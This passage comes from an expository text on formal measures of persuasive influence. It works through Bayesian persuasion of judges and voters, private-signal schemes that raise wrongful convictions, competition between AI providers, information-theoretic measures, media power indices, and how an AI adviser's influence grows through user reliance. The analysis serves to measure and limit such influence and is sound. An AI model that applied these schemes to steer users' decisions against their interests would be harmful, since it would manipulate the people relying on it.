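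A study that records decisions gives a lower bound on a sender's power to persuade. If a set of messages raises the conviction rate to 50 percent, a sender who can use them with the same judges can get at least 50 percent. But the same figure could come from a nearly perfect prosecutor facing Bayesian judges, with whom no prosecutor could get more than 60 percent. It could also come from a clumsy prosecutor facing judges who neglect the base rate, with whom a better prosecutor could get 76 percent with one report and almost 100 percent with ten.

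## Several receivers and several senders

So far the prosecutor has faced one judge at a time, with no competing sender. An AI provider may advise millions of people whose decisions affect one another and who can also ask its rivals. A sender with several receivers can have more influence than the single-judge formula predicts, but competition from other senders can take that influence away.

### Obedience in games

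In a game, each player's best action may depend on what the others do. A signal can therefore influence a player by changing both what she believes about the state and what she expects the others to do. Bergemann and Morris extend the obedience condition to cover both.

Suppose a designer recommends an action to each player. Let σ(a | ω) be the probability of the list of recommendations a in state ω, where aᵢ is player i's own recommendation and a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's. The recommendations form a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. For every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative action bᵢ,

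sum over ω and a₋ᵢ of μ₀(ω) σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | ω) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω)] ≥ 0

With one player, this gives the obedience conditions that determine the single judge's inducible set. If the players have their own information, the condition must hold whatever each player already knows.

Suppose two judges each get 1 for a correct vote and a bonus of 0.25 for voting the same way as the other. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. A judge who believes in guilt with probability μ, and expects her colleague to convict, gets μ + 0.25 from convicting and 1 − μ from acquitting. She therefore follows a recommendation to convict once μ reaches 0.375. The prosecutor can get both judges to convict in 80 percent of cases (0.3/0.375), compared with 60 percent without the bonus.

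But at a belief of 0.375, acquitting together is also an equilibrium for the judges. The 80 percent conviction rate depends on their choosing the equilibrium the prosecutor recommends. If they acquitted whenever acquitting together was an equilibrium, a public investigation would have to raise their belief above 0.625 to get a conviction, because only then does each judge prefer to convict whatever the other does. The conviction rate would then be at most just under 48 percent.

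Bergemann and Morris interpret information design in two ways. In the literal interpretation, a real designer commits to providing the information that suits her best. In the metaphorical interpretation, an analyst who doesn't know what the players know uses the same mathematics to find every outcome that some information could produce, without assuming that anyone designed it. An analyst who knew only the two judges' prior and payoffs could predict that they both convict in between 0 and 80 percent of cases. If court records showed 90 percent, no information could explain it, and the analyst would have to question the prior, the payoffs or the assumption that the judges use Bayes' rule.

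A large set of possible outcomes means that the players' behaviour depends heavily on what they learn, but it measures someone's power over them only if that person controls what they learn.

### Public and private signals

Now suppose that three judges vote and two votes are enough to convict. The prior probability of guilt is again 0.3. Each judge cares only whether her own vote is right, so she votes to convict if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5.

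If the prosecutor can only make public announcements, the three judges always hold the same belief and vote the same way. The court then behaves like a single judge, and the prosecutor gets convictions in at most 60 percent of cases.

With private signals, he can tell different judges different things. When the defendant is guilty, he tells all three "guilty". When the defendant is innocent, he follows this rule:

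- With probability 9/14, he picks two judges at random, tells them "guilty" and tells the third "innocent".
- With probability 5/14, he tells all three "innocent".

The judges know the rule, but each hears only her own report. If the defendant is innocent, any given judge hears "guilty" with probability 9/14 × 2/3 = 3/7. This is the same probability as in the single-judge investigation, so "guilty" again raises her belief to exactly 0.5 and she votes to convict. The court convicts every guilty defendant and 9/14 of the innocent ones, for a conviction rate of

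0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.75

No other private signal gets the prosecutor more convictions. A judge follows a "guilty" signal only if at least half of the defendants who receive it are guilty. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so she votes to convict at most 30 innocent ones. The three judges together cast at most 90 such votes, and each wrongful conviction takes two, so the court can convict at most 45 innocent people and 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor reaches this limit because he never has all three judges vote to convict an innocent defendant.

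The advantage of private signals depends on the voting rule.

| Votes needed out of three | Public signal | Private signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Larger courts that decide by simple majority are easier to manipulate. With private signals, the conviction rate can reach 80 percent for five judges and approaches 90 percent as the number of judges grows.

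*A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli and Babichenko 2022) gives a general result that explains these numbers. Suppose each receiver can end up with one of two beliefs. The two beliefs and the prior fix the average share of receivers who hold the higher belief in each state, but the sender can spread the actual share around that average however he likes. For the judges, the two beliefs are 0.5 and 0. The average share at 0.5 is 1 if the defendant is guilty and 3/7 if he is innocent. For an innocent defendant, the prosecutor makes the actual share either 2/3, which is just enough to convict, or 0, so that it averages 3/7. The paper also shows that when all receivers are alike and the sender cares only about how many of them act, concavification again gives his value. Here it is applied to the prosecutor's payoff as a function of the share of judges who convict.

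Each judge votes correctly 70 percent of the time, the same as if she always acquitted. The court convicts all 30 guilty defendants but acquits only 25 of the 70 innocent ones, so its accuracy falls to 55 percent. The theorem that free information cannot hurt a receiver holds for each judge's own vote, but it does not apply to the court's verdict.

The scheme would fail if the judges compared reports. All three hear "guilty" only when the defendant is guilty, and exactly two hear it only when the defendant is innocent, so the judges would always know the truth and the conviction rate would be 30 percent. The scheme also fails if the judges care about the court's verdict instead of their own votes. A judge's vote changes the verdict only when exactly one of her colleagues votes to convict. If she has heard "guilty" and the others obey their reports, this happens only when the defendant is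 innocent, so she would rather acquit.

### What two receivers can believe at once

With two receivers, Bayes plausibility no longer guarantees that some signal can produce the beliefs a sender wants. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.5, and a sender wants one judge to be certain of guilt and the other certain of innocence, with the roles reversed half of the time. Each judge's beliefs would average to 0.5, but no signal can produce this combination, because Bayesians who understand the signal can be certain only of what is true, and the two judges' beliefs contradict each other.

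Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, derive the general limits from Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot hold different posteriors if those posteriors are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. The 2020 paper's version also covers people who only roughly know each other's beliefs. For any set A₁ of beliefs for judge 1 and any set A₂ for judge 2,

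Pr(guilty, judge 1 in A₁) − Pr(guilty, judge 2 in A₂) ≤ Pr(judge 1 in A₁, judge 2 not in A₂)

Only cases in which judge 1's belief is in A₁ and judge 2's is outside A₂ can make the left-hand side positive, so it cannot exceed the probability of those cases. Arieli and colleagues credit a 1995 paper by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera with the converse for two receivers and two states. If a joint distribution of beliefs satisfies this inequality for all sets, and also with the judges' roles exchanged, some signal can produce it.

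For example, suppose the prior is 0.5 and each judge's final belief is either r or 1 − r, each half of the time. Arieli and colleagues show that the judges must then agree with probability at least 2r − 1, so a sender can divide them much more often when their opinions are weak. If r is 0.9, they agree at least 80 percent of the time. If r is 2/3, they need to agree only a third of the time, so a judge who leans towards guilt can expect her colleague to lean the other way.

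With three or more receivers, a joint distribution of beliefs can be impossible even if each pair's beliefs are possible. For example, three judges cannot hold independent beliefs that are each uniform between 0 and 1, although any two of them can. Arieli and colleagues give a general test based on an imaginary trader who buys and sells a claim that pays 1 if the defendant is guilty. He trades with each judge at a price equal to her belief, which is fair on average, so he cannot expect a profit. A joint distribution is possible exactly when no trading plan gives him an expected profit under the most pessimistic assumption about whether the defendant is guilty.

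These limits also restrict a sender who wants to polarise people. Arieli and colleagues find that if his payoff is the squared difference between two receivers' beliefs, he does best by telling one everything and the other nothing, which gives him an expected payoff of p(1 − p) at prior p. Arieli and Babichenko extend this to any even number of receivers, measuring polarisation by the variance of beliefs, and find that the sender does best by fully informing half of them. If his payoff gives more weight to large differences, for instance by cubing them instead of squaring them, he can sometimes do better with a subtler signal.

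Similarly, the prosecutor in our example can make two judges vote differently in 60 percent of cases, without telling either anything false, by showing his usual investigation to one and nothing to the other. No signal makes them disagree more often.

### Voters who all lose

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that even a public signal can leave every receiver worse off. In its example, three voters decide by simple majority whether to adopt a proposal, and there are three equally likely states. In each state, the proposal gives one voter a payoff of 1.1 and each of the other two a payoff of −1. The status quo gives everyone 0.

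With no information, each voter expects (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 from the proposal, so all three reject it. With full information, the two losers vote it down. But a politician who wants it to pass can run a pilot test that rules out, at random, one of the two states that did not occur. Suppose the test rules out the state in which voter C would win. Voters A and B then each have an even chance of winning and expect (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05, so they outvote C. If the test rules out a different state, the other two voters likewise form a majority in favor. The proposal always passes, and each voter's expected payoff before the test is −0.3.

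All three voters update correctly and vote for what is best for them. The guarantee for a single receiver fails because a voter can ignore the test but can't stop the other two from acting on it. Alonso and Câmara prove that, under simple majority rule, the politician's influence always leaves a majority no better off, and strictly worse off whenever he relies on different winning coalitions after different results. A majority can be worse off even if the voters rank the states in the same order and would all agree if they knew the truth.

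A stricter voting rule can protect voters. In the example, the three voters' payoffs from the proposal add up to −0.9 in every state, so no test could win all three votes. Alonso and Câmara find that every voter prefers unanimity to any other rule if voters rank the states in the same order and would agree under full information. A stricter rule may block good proposals, but it forces the politician to provide better information.

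The politician's persuasion gain is 1, the largest possible, even though every voter is fully rational. Measuring power over one voter at a time would not reveal this, because no single voter's approval decides the outcome.

### A rival who discloses everything

Now return to a single judge and add a second sender who tells her the whole truth. She convicts exactly the guilty, 30 percent of defendants, whether or not the prosecutor investigates. His gain is therefore zero, although his evidence, his credibility and the judge's preferences are the same as when his gain was 0.6. With the earlier witness who is right 80 percent of the time, his gain is 0.12, because he can raise the conviction rate only from 38 to 50 percent. So the persuasion gain describes a sender in a particular situation, and it can change without any change in the sender. (Andrea Prat's index of media power, which the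 next section describes, also has to take rival sources into account.)

A rival may disclose everything out of self-interest. Suppose a defence lawyer wants acquittals and, like the prosecutor, can commit to any investigation. If the combined evidence leaves the judge's belief between 0 and 0.5, the prosecutor can gain by revealing more, because some of the defendants the judge is about to acquit are guilty. If it leaves her belief at 0.5 or higher but below 1, the defence lawyer can gain by revealing more. One of them therefore wants to reveal more unless the judge is certain, so she learns the truth in every equilibrium.

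To measure a sender's power among rivals, we have to decide whether the rivals may change their signals when he drops out. If we hold the defence lawyer's disclosure fixed, the prosecutor's gain is zero. But if the defence lawyer can respond to the prosecutor's absence, he has no reason to reveal anything, since the judge acquits by default. The conviction rate would then fall from 30 percent to zero, so by this measure the prosecutor's influence is 0.3.

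### When competition adds information

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica give a condition under which competition between senders does not make the outcome less informative than collusion would. Each sender must be able to bring about on his own any feasible outcome that is more informative, whatever the others do. The result assumes that the senders move simultaneously and do not randomise over signals.

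Suppose an equilibrium were less informative than the signal the senders would choose together to maximise their total payoff. Any one of them could switch to that more informative outcome, and since none does, each must be at least as well off in the equilibrium. Their total payoff is then at least as high as under collusion, and since collusion maximises the total, the two must be equal.

The condition can fail when the senders hold complementary evidence. Suppose one laboratory has an encrypted test result, another has the key, and the judge can use neither without the other. Both laboratories want convictions. If they cooperated, they could reveal which defendants are guilty and get a conviction rate of at least 30 percent. But if each expects the other to stay silent, neither can change the judge's belief by disclosing its own part, so silence is an equilibrium and she acquits everyone.

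Fei Li and Peter Norman, in *On Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Senders* (2018), show that adding a sender can also reduce information if the senders speak in turn, cannot correlate their signals freely, or randomise over signals. As an example of speaking in turn, suppose the judge gives a short sentence when her belief in guilt is between 0.5 and 0.9 and a long one when it is 0.9 or higher. The prosecutor needs the defendant to testify in another trial soon, so he gets 1 for a short sentence, 0 for an acquittal and −1 for a long sentence. If he were the only sender, he would run his usual investigation and get short sentences 60 percent of the time.

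Suppose a second investigator reports after the prosecutor and is equally happy with any result except a short sentence. Whenever his evidence would lead to a short sentence, she investigates further until the judge either acquits or gives a long one. The prosecutor can therefore no longer gain from investigating. If he stays silent, the judge acquits, so the second investigator stays silent too. The judge then learns less than she would have from the prosecutor alone, because neither sender provides any evidence.

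### Competition between AI providers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a user who can consult several AI models, none of which is fully aligned with her goals. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model replies at every point in a conversation. The user knows these rules, talks to the models and then acts. Her payoff u and each provider's payoff Uᵢ depend on her action and the state, and lie between 0 and 1.

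Their main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to hers. There must be weights wᵢ that are at least 0 and sum to 1, and a constant c, such that

|sum over i of wᵢ Uᵢ(a, ω) + c − u(a, ω)| ≤ ε for every action a and state ω

The receiver's payoff function lies within ε of the convex hull of the providers' payoff functions, apart from a constant. For example, a doctor might consult models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drug. If every company has a model, these biases can cancel out in the average.

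Suppose a perfectly aligned provider could tell the user enough for her to choose her best action. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium she then gets at least what she would get from that provider, minus 2ε. To prove this, they consider what would happen if one of the actual providers switched to the aligned provider's rule. The user would then take her best action, whichever provider switched. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs is no higher after the switch than before it. This average is within ε of her own payoff both before and after, so her equilibrium payoff is at most 2ε lower than her payoff after the switch.

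They also prove the same 2ε bound when the user tests all the models and then uses only the best one. This version doesn't require that an aligned provider could lead her to her best action. If she were doing worse than the bound, at least one provider would gain by offering the aligned rule and getting her to choose its model. A third version covers users who choose better actions more often but not always. It adds error terms and needs an assumption about how the user's information overlaps with the models'.

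Having several advisers is not enough if they ignore one another. In an example by Collina and colleagues, the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets a payoff of 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer have payoffs that add up to hers. If each acts as though he were her only source, the prosecutor says nothing because the judge convicts by default, and the defence lawyer runs a test that clears all of the innocent and half of the guilty. The judge then gets 5/3 on average, the same as with no information. When the two take each other into account, the theorem guarantees her 2, the same as she would get from full disclosure.

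The convex-hull condition is sufficient but not necessary. The prosecutor and defence lawyer in our earlier example care only about the verdict, so no average of their payoffs depends on who is guilty. The smallest possible ε is therefore 1/2, and the theorem guarantees the judge nothing, yet competition still makes them reveal everything. Collina and colleagues cite Ravindran and Cui's result that senders with directly opposed interests reveal the state in every equilibrium, under a condition that requires a different best action for each state. The judge has one verdict for each state, but most decisions have far more possible states than actions.

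### Testing the convex-hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of models could match a person's judgements better than any single model. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, 100 differently worded prompts and had it score 1,000 ethical scenarios and rate films. Compared with the best single prompt, the best weighted average reduced mean squared error by about 52 percent on ethics and about 71 percent on films. An equally weighted average did worse than the best single prompt on films. In survey data, mixtures of nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than the best single model.

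This is only modest support for the condition. In the ethics test, the "human" scores came from the same model with the original prompt, which makes a good match easier. The theorem also limits the largest error over all actions and states, but the average error can be low even when the error is large in a few important cases.

They also computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers, in which the user picks one model. Her payoff was never below the theoretical bound and was often well above it. In most cases, adding a second provider raised her payoff considerably.

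### Providers with the same bias

If all providers share a bias, every weighted average of their payoffs has it too, however many providers there are. Collina and colleagues calculate how many providers would be enough if their payoffs were independent random draws that equalled the user's on average. For two verdicts and two states, their formula gives 254 providers for a 95 percent chance that ε is at most 0.1, though this estimate is cautious and fewer might be enough. But providers that train on similar data and copy one another's methods may well make the same mistakes, and then their payoffs would be neither independent nor equal to the user's on average.

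A shared bias does harm only if it is strong enough to change what the providers want the user to do. Suppose the user is a judge, and every provider gets 1 for a just verdict plus a bonus for each conviction. If the bonus is 0.5, each provider still wants the judge to acquit the innocent, so each would willingly tell the judge everything. Once the bonus exceeds 1, they all want the judge to convict everyone.

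In the extreme case, all providers want only convictions, and the prior is again 0.3. In one equilibrium, they all report the result of the same 3/7 test, so the outcome is the same as with a single prosecutor. Letting the judge pick the best provider doesn't help her. She would choose one that offered full disclosure, but none has a reason to offer it, because the conviction rate would fall from 60 to 30 percent and providers in this model care about what she does, not about being chosen. A large enough fee for each user might change that.

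Measuring each provider's gain separately would also miss their combined influence. Any one of them could stop reporting without changing any verdict, because the others would still report the same result. Each therefore has a persuasion gain of zero, although together they raise the conviction rate from 0 to 60 percent.

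## Other formal measures of influence over beliefs

Researchers in information theory, machine learning and media economics have measured influence in ways that need fewer inputs than the persuasion value or are used for a different question. We can calculate most of their measures for the prosecutor and the judge, and they often rank the influence of senders or signals differently than the persuasion value does.

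### Bits of information about guilt

Information theory measures the judge's uncertainty by its entropy. If she thinks the probability of guilt is p, this is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when she is certain and 1 bit when p is 0.5. At the prior of 0.3, it is 0.88 bits. The mutual information between guilt and a report is how much the report reduces this entropy on average.

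Full disclosure removes all of the judge's uncertainty, so it conveys 0.88 bits of information. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves her at a belief of 0.5, with a full bit of uncertainty, 60 percent of the time and certain the rest of the time. On average 0.6 bits of uncertainty remain, so the investigation conveys only 0.28 bits. It produces twice as many convictions as full disclosure with about a third of the information, so a prosecutor who tried to maximise information would halve his conviction rate.

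The two reports in his investigation show the same mismatch. The "guilty" report makes the judge more uncertain, raising her entropy from 0.88 bits to 1. To avoid negative amounts of information, we can score each report by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over states of posterior × log₂(posterior/prior), which averages to the mutual information. By this score, "guilty" carries 0.13 bits and "innocent" carries 0.51. When we weight the reports by how often they occur, nearly three quarters of the information comes from "innocent" reports, which lead to acquittals she would have given anyway.

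Mutual information also does not depend on what the judge does with her beliefs. If she would acquit regardless of what she believes, the investigation still gives her 0.28 bits of information, although the prosecutor has no influence over the verdict.

### How far beliefs move

We could instead measure how much the judge's belief changes. A Bayesian's average change is always zero, so we square the changes before averaging them. For the best investigation, this gives

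0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06

For full disclosure, it is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. The two signals rank in the same order as when measured in bits, and in the opposite order from their conviction rates.

| | Best investigation | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction rate | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.28 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Expected squared movement | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The figure of 0.21 is also the variance of a belief of 0.3, which is 0.3 × 0.7. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin emphasise the general result that, for a Bayesian, the expected squared movement of beliefs equals the expected fall in variance. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) also discusses this result. The best investigation leaves a variance of 0.25 with probability 0.6 and of 0 otherwise, an average of 0.15, so variance falls by 0.06. If the judge eventually learns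 the truth, her expected total squared movement is 0.21, however many reports she hears.

Augenblick and Rabin use this equality to test whether people update rationally. Suppose a judge ignores the base rate entirely. An empty report moves her belief from 0.3 to 0.5, and the truth later moves it to 0 or 1. Her total squared movement is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29, which is too much for a Bayesian who started at 0.3.

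With two states and one report, the difference between expected movement and the expected fall in variance is

(1 − 2q) × (average posterior − q)

where q is her belief before the report. The test is therefore a check on Bayes plausibility, although a single report cannot fail it when q is 0.5. It needs only a record of beliefs across many cases, and nobody has to know which defendants were guilty. This seems a better use for belief movement than as a measure of power. If people's beliefs fail the test, the persuasion value may not be a reliable ceiling on what a sender can do to them.

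### Which measures of information fit a decision

Frankel and Kamenica ask when a measure of information corresponds to the benefit of news to a decision-maker. They define the value of a piece of news as the receiver's expected payoff from her new best action minus her expected payoff from her old one, both calculated at her new belief. If the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt rises from 0.49 to 0.9, she switches from acquitting to convicting, which raises her chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.9. If it rises from 0.51 to 0.9, she convicts either way, so the news has no value to her.

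They call a measure of information valid if it equals this value for some decision problem. Frankel and Kamenica prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

- News that leaves the belief unchanged contains no information.
- No news contains a negative amount of information.
- The expected total from two signals is the same whichever one the receiver sees first.

Kullback–Leibler divergence and squared distance both pass, but the plain distance between two beliefs fails, as does every other metric in the mathematical sense.

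Plain distance fails because its total depends on whether the judge sees the prosecutor's best investigation before learning the truth. If she does, the investigation moves her belief by 0.24 on average (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3), and learning the truth adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, for a total of 0.54. If she learns the truth at once, the average movement is 0.42. Squared distance gives 0.21 either way. A court that paid an investigator by plain distance would therefore reward him for releasing a weak result first. Frankel and Kamenica show that valid measures are the only payment schemes that never give anyone a reason to delay information.

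They also prove that every valid measure has a matching measure of uncertainty, and that the expected information in a signal equals the expected fall in that uncertainty. Kullback–Leibler divergence matches entropy, and squared distance matches variance. Full disclosure removes all uncertainty, so no signal can score higher on any valid measure. Therefore, no valid measure of information could reproduce the prosecutor's ranking, in which the 3/7 test ranks above full disclosure.

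These measures score news by its value to the receiver. Suppose we instead score it by the change in the prosecutor's payoff v̂. This score meets the conditions on unchanged beliefs and on order, the latter because successive changes in v̂ add up to the overall change. But it can be negative. At a prior of 0.6, the prosecutor would get a conviction without any news, so proof of innocence lowers his payoff.

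For two states, Frankel and Kamenica show that every valid measure is a weighted sum of the benefits to receivers with different thresholds for action. Squared distance weights all thresholds equally, while bits give extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. So squared distance is the right measure of how much news benefits a population of judges whose thresholds are spread evenly. But the prosecutor's persuasion gain with those judges is zero, as we saw earlier.

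### Influence between agents' actions

Another approach ignores beliefs and looks at whether one agent's actions depend on another's. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, adapt single-agent empowerment, which counts the outcomes an agent can distinguishably bring about. Their version, transfer empowerment, is the capacity of the channel from agent k's action to agent j's next action:

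Transfer empowerment(s) = maximum over policies of k of I(Aʲ at t + 1; Aᵏ at t | s)

The maximum is taken over hypothetical policies, so agent k may never act in the way that achieves it. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani had earlier measured the channel from one agent's action to the other agent's sensors. If a judge hears every report but always acquits, a prosecutor who can send either of two reports would have 1 bit by the sensor version and 0 bits by the action version. Van der Heiden and colleagues prefer the action version because the influence then has to pass through the other agent's decision.

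Van der Heiden and colleagues add transfer empowerment to the agents' reward to encourage the influence it measures. Their aim is to stop agents that train together from relying on fixed expectations about each other. In their simulations, a speaker knows which landmark is the target and sends symbols to a listener, who has to move there. The easiest task has three landmarks and three symbols, while the hardest has six landmarks, only five symbols, and obstacles. They report that adding transfer empowerment improves performance.

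Transfer empowerment is 1 bit for the prosecutor if the judge trusts him and 0 if the judge always acquits. Ordinary empowerment has the same values when the model extends to the verdict. But transfer empowerment is also 0 for the forger, since nothing he does affects the judge's own decision, so it passes the test that single-agent empowerment failed. It would still be 1 bit for someone who could get either verdict by bribing or threatening the judge, so it does not isolate influence through beliefs.

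The 1 bit figure also assumes that the judge always interprets a message the same way. To achieve the capacity, the prosecutor would have to send "guilty" half of the time, whether or not the defendant was guilty. A judge who knew this would learn nothing from the report and would always acquit. The calculation assumes that she keeps convicting whenever the report is "guilty", as if he were still running the 3/7 test. In the persuasion model, changing the signal changes what each message means to her.

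Transfer empowerment measures whether a message would change the judge's action, regardless of how often the prosecutor could credibly send it. If only 1 percent of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor's best investigation produces convictions in 2 percent of cases. But a "guilty" report from that investigation still leads the judge to convict, so the prosecutor's transfer empowerment is still 1 bit.

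Social influence, a measure that Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Like the persuasion rate, it describes influence under the messages the sender actually uses. It is 0.97 bits for the prosecutor's best investigation, which is the entropy of a verdict that is guilty 60 percent of the time. It is 0.88 bits for full disclosure.

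Unlike the belief measures, social influence ranks the two signals as the prosecutor does, but only because a conviction rate of 60 percent is closer to an even split than one of 30 percent. At a prior of 0.49, his best investigation leads to conviction 98 percent of the time, and social influence falls to 0.14 bits. This happens because, as Van der Heiden and colleagues point out, mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either agent's actions, so a sender who nearly always gets the same action from the receiver will score close to zero.

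Transfer empowerment avoids this cap, but computing it for every pair of agents takes much more computation as the number of agents grows. An earlier version of the work, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), suggests using the capacity from all the agents' joint actions to the next state instead, which takes less computation. This substitute loses transfer empowerment's main advantage as a measure of influence over other agents, because it would again count a forger's effect on the verdict.

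### Media power

*Media Power* (Prat, 2015) develops a measure of power over beliefs and estimates it with survey data. It defines a media organisation's power as its ability to get voters to choose differently from how they would if the news were unbiased. The baseline is therefore unbiased reporting, whereas the persuasion gain compares the sender's result with the result if the sender had stayed silent.

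According to a World Economic Forum article (2014), the index measures how far a media owner could change how people vote if the owner cared only about helping one party and people took the news at face value. The result is an upper bound, intended to help regulators judge how much damage a given pattern of ownership could do.

The main input to the index is the attention share. If a voter follows n news sources, each has an attention share of 1/n for her, and a source she doesn't follow has none. Averaging over voters gives the organisation's overall attention share, a. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, derive the simplest version of the index from a.

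Suppose candidate B would win a share s of the votes if all reporting were unbiased. An organisation that backs candidate A wins over a share a of the electorate, whichever way those people would have voted. B is left with (1 − a)s. A can at least tie as long as this is no more than 1/2, so the strongest opponent the organisation can hold to a tie has s = 1/(2(1 − a)). That opponent's lead would have been 2s − 1, which gives

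Power = a/(1 − a)

with a maximum of 1. An organisation with an attention share of 1/5 has a power of 1/4, so it could turn a result of 62.5 to 37.5 percent into a tie.

The index depends on both the size of a source's audience and how many other sources that audience uses. In Kennedy and Prat's example, six sources each reach a third of the population. One of them is the only source its audience uses, so its attention share is 1/3 and its power is 1/2. The audience of another also uses two other sources, so its attention share is 1/9 and its power is 1/8.

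### The worst case for voters

In Prat's full model, voters can suspect bias and remember different amounts of news. Outlets receive many news items, each favouring one candidate or the other. A biased owner can drop the items he dislikes, and voters do not see how many he dropped. The model therefore differs from Bayesian persuasion, in which the receiver knows the signal.

Voters in the model use Bayes' rule, but they may be wrong about how likely an owner is to be biased. Prat looks for the belief that gives the owner the most influence, rather than assuming a particular one, and finds that it is the belief that the owner is almost certainly honest.

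Voters' memory has a less obvious effect on the power index. If each voter remembers one item, an outlet with attention share a has an index of a/(1 − a). If voters remember a great many, the index depends on the outlet's attention share among median voters, and an outlet that reaches less than half of the electorate has no power. A mixture can give an outlet more power than either case. In Prat's example, a website with an attention share of 15 percent has an index of 0.176 if everyone remembers one item, zero if everyone remembers a great many, and 0.5 under the worst mixture.

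In that mixture, the 30 percent of voters who use the website as one of three sources remember many items. They all vote for A as long as most of the items they see favour A, which remains the case until three quarters of unbiased news favours B. Most of the other voters remember only one item, so some of them also vote for A by chance. In this example, well-informed voters vote as the owner wants more reliably than voters who have hardly followed the news.

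We can apply Prat's worst case to the prosecutor. Suppose there are many judges, and each hears one report and believes it. A share *a* of the judges hear from the prosecutor, and the rest hear from an honest investigator. The prosecutor always reports "guilty", so the conviction rate is 0.3 + 0.7*a*, which reaches 100 percent if every judge hears only from him. He needs an attention share *a* of only 3/7 to reach 60 percent, the most he could get from Bayesian judges who heard only from him.

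### Estimates of media power

Prat uses a 2012 telephone survey of news habits in the United States to calculate a power of 0.22 for News Corp, which then owned Fox News, 0.15 for Comcast and 0.12 for Time Warner. These figures assume that voters remember one news item each and do not suspect bias. Under these assumptions, News Corp could at most have turned a candidate's 61 to 39 percent defeat into a tie. The worst-case figures are roughly twice as high.

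Estimates based on observed effects are much lower. Prat assumes that only a share ν of voters are naive and that nobody can manipulate the rest, which replaces a with νa in the formula. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the arrival of Fox News raised the Republican vote share by at most 0.7 percentage points. This corresponds to a power of 0.014 and requires only 8.5 percent of voters to be naive. Even so, Prat estimates that News Corp would have about a 9 percent chance of being able to swing a presidential election, because so many have been close. The reliability of the calibrated index depends on the evidence about how viewers respond. With a different study of Fox News, he gets a power of 0.087, about six times as high.

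The estimates also depend on the survey method. Kennedy and Prat use a 2017 online survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries and find a power of 0.12 for News Corp, about half the 2012 figure. Some of the fall may be real, but people in online surveys also report using more sources, which lowers each source's attention share. The BBC's power is 0.34 in the online survey and 0.65 in a face-to-face survey from the previous year.

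Kennedy and Prat treat news aggregators as sources, even if they produce no news, because their owners could change the algorithm to favour one side. The same reasoning would apply to an AI assistant that summarises the news. Suppose a fifth of voters get all their political information from one assistant and nobody else uses it. Its power is 0.25 if all voters are naive, but only about 0.02 if a tenth of them are. The simple index would be the same if three fifths of voters used the assistant alongside two other sources.

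Researchers still use attention shares to study media ownership. In *Who Owns the Online Media?*, Matter and Widmer (2026) trace the owners of 4,578 online outlets that regularly cover politics, across ten countries. They measure market shares by web traffic and report that these correlate strongly with attention shares similar to Prat's. Market concentration is mostly low to moderate, and the United States has the least concentrated market at the level of individual sites and their immediate owners. The power index can still be high when concentration is low, as Prat found in the United States, because most voters there use very few of the many available sources.

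Matter and Widmer also provide evidence on whether the index should add up all the outlets with one owner. On a scale from 0 to 1, the coverage of two outlets with the same immediate owner has an average similarity of 0.42, compared with 0.04 for outlets with different owners. When ownership changed between 2020 and 2023, the similarity of the same pair's coverage was 0.33 higher with a shared owner than without one. Part of this similarity probably comes from sharing articles to save money, since it also appears in non-political news. But the link between ownership and tone is about twice as strong for political events, which would be surprising if owners were only cutting costs.

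### Reliance on an adviser

The media index takes people's habits as fixed, but Oberman studies a relationship in which an AI adviser can change them. In his example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and after a year she can no longer find the route alone. Her goals haven't changed, but the assistant now has more influence over where she goes.

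His influence coefficient, ε, is the share of behaviour that follows the advice. With probability ε the person does what the message directs, and with probability 1 − ε she does what she would have done anyway. Reliance then changes from one round to the next:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(m)(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η(m) is how strongly message m builds it. Suppose a judge starts with no reliance on an adviser, δ is 0.05, and every message has an η of 0.2. Her reliance rises to 0.2, then 0.35, then 0.46, and approaches 0.8. A message can build reliance even if it recommends what the person would have done anyway, so the adviser's influence could grow for a long time without changing any of her verdicts.

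Oberman measures the adviser's power by how far the adviser could move the person's behaviour from its default. Formally, this is the largest total variation distance between the occupancy measures with and without the adviser, holding ε fixed. (The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.) A judge who acquits everyone by default will convict in a share ε of cases if the adviser always recommends conviction, so the adviser's power over her is ε.

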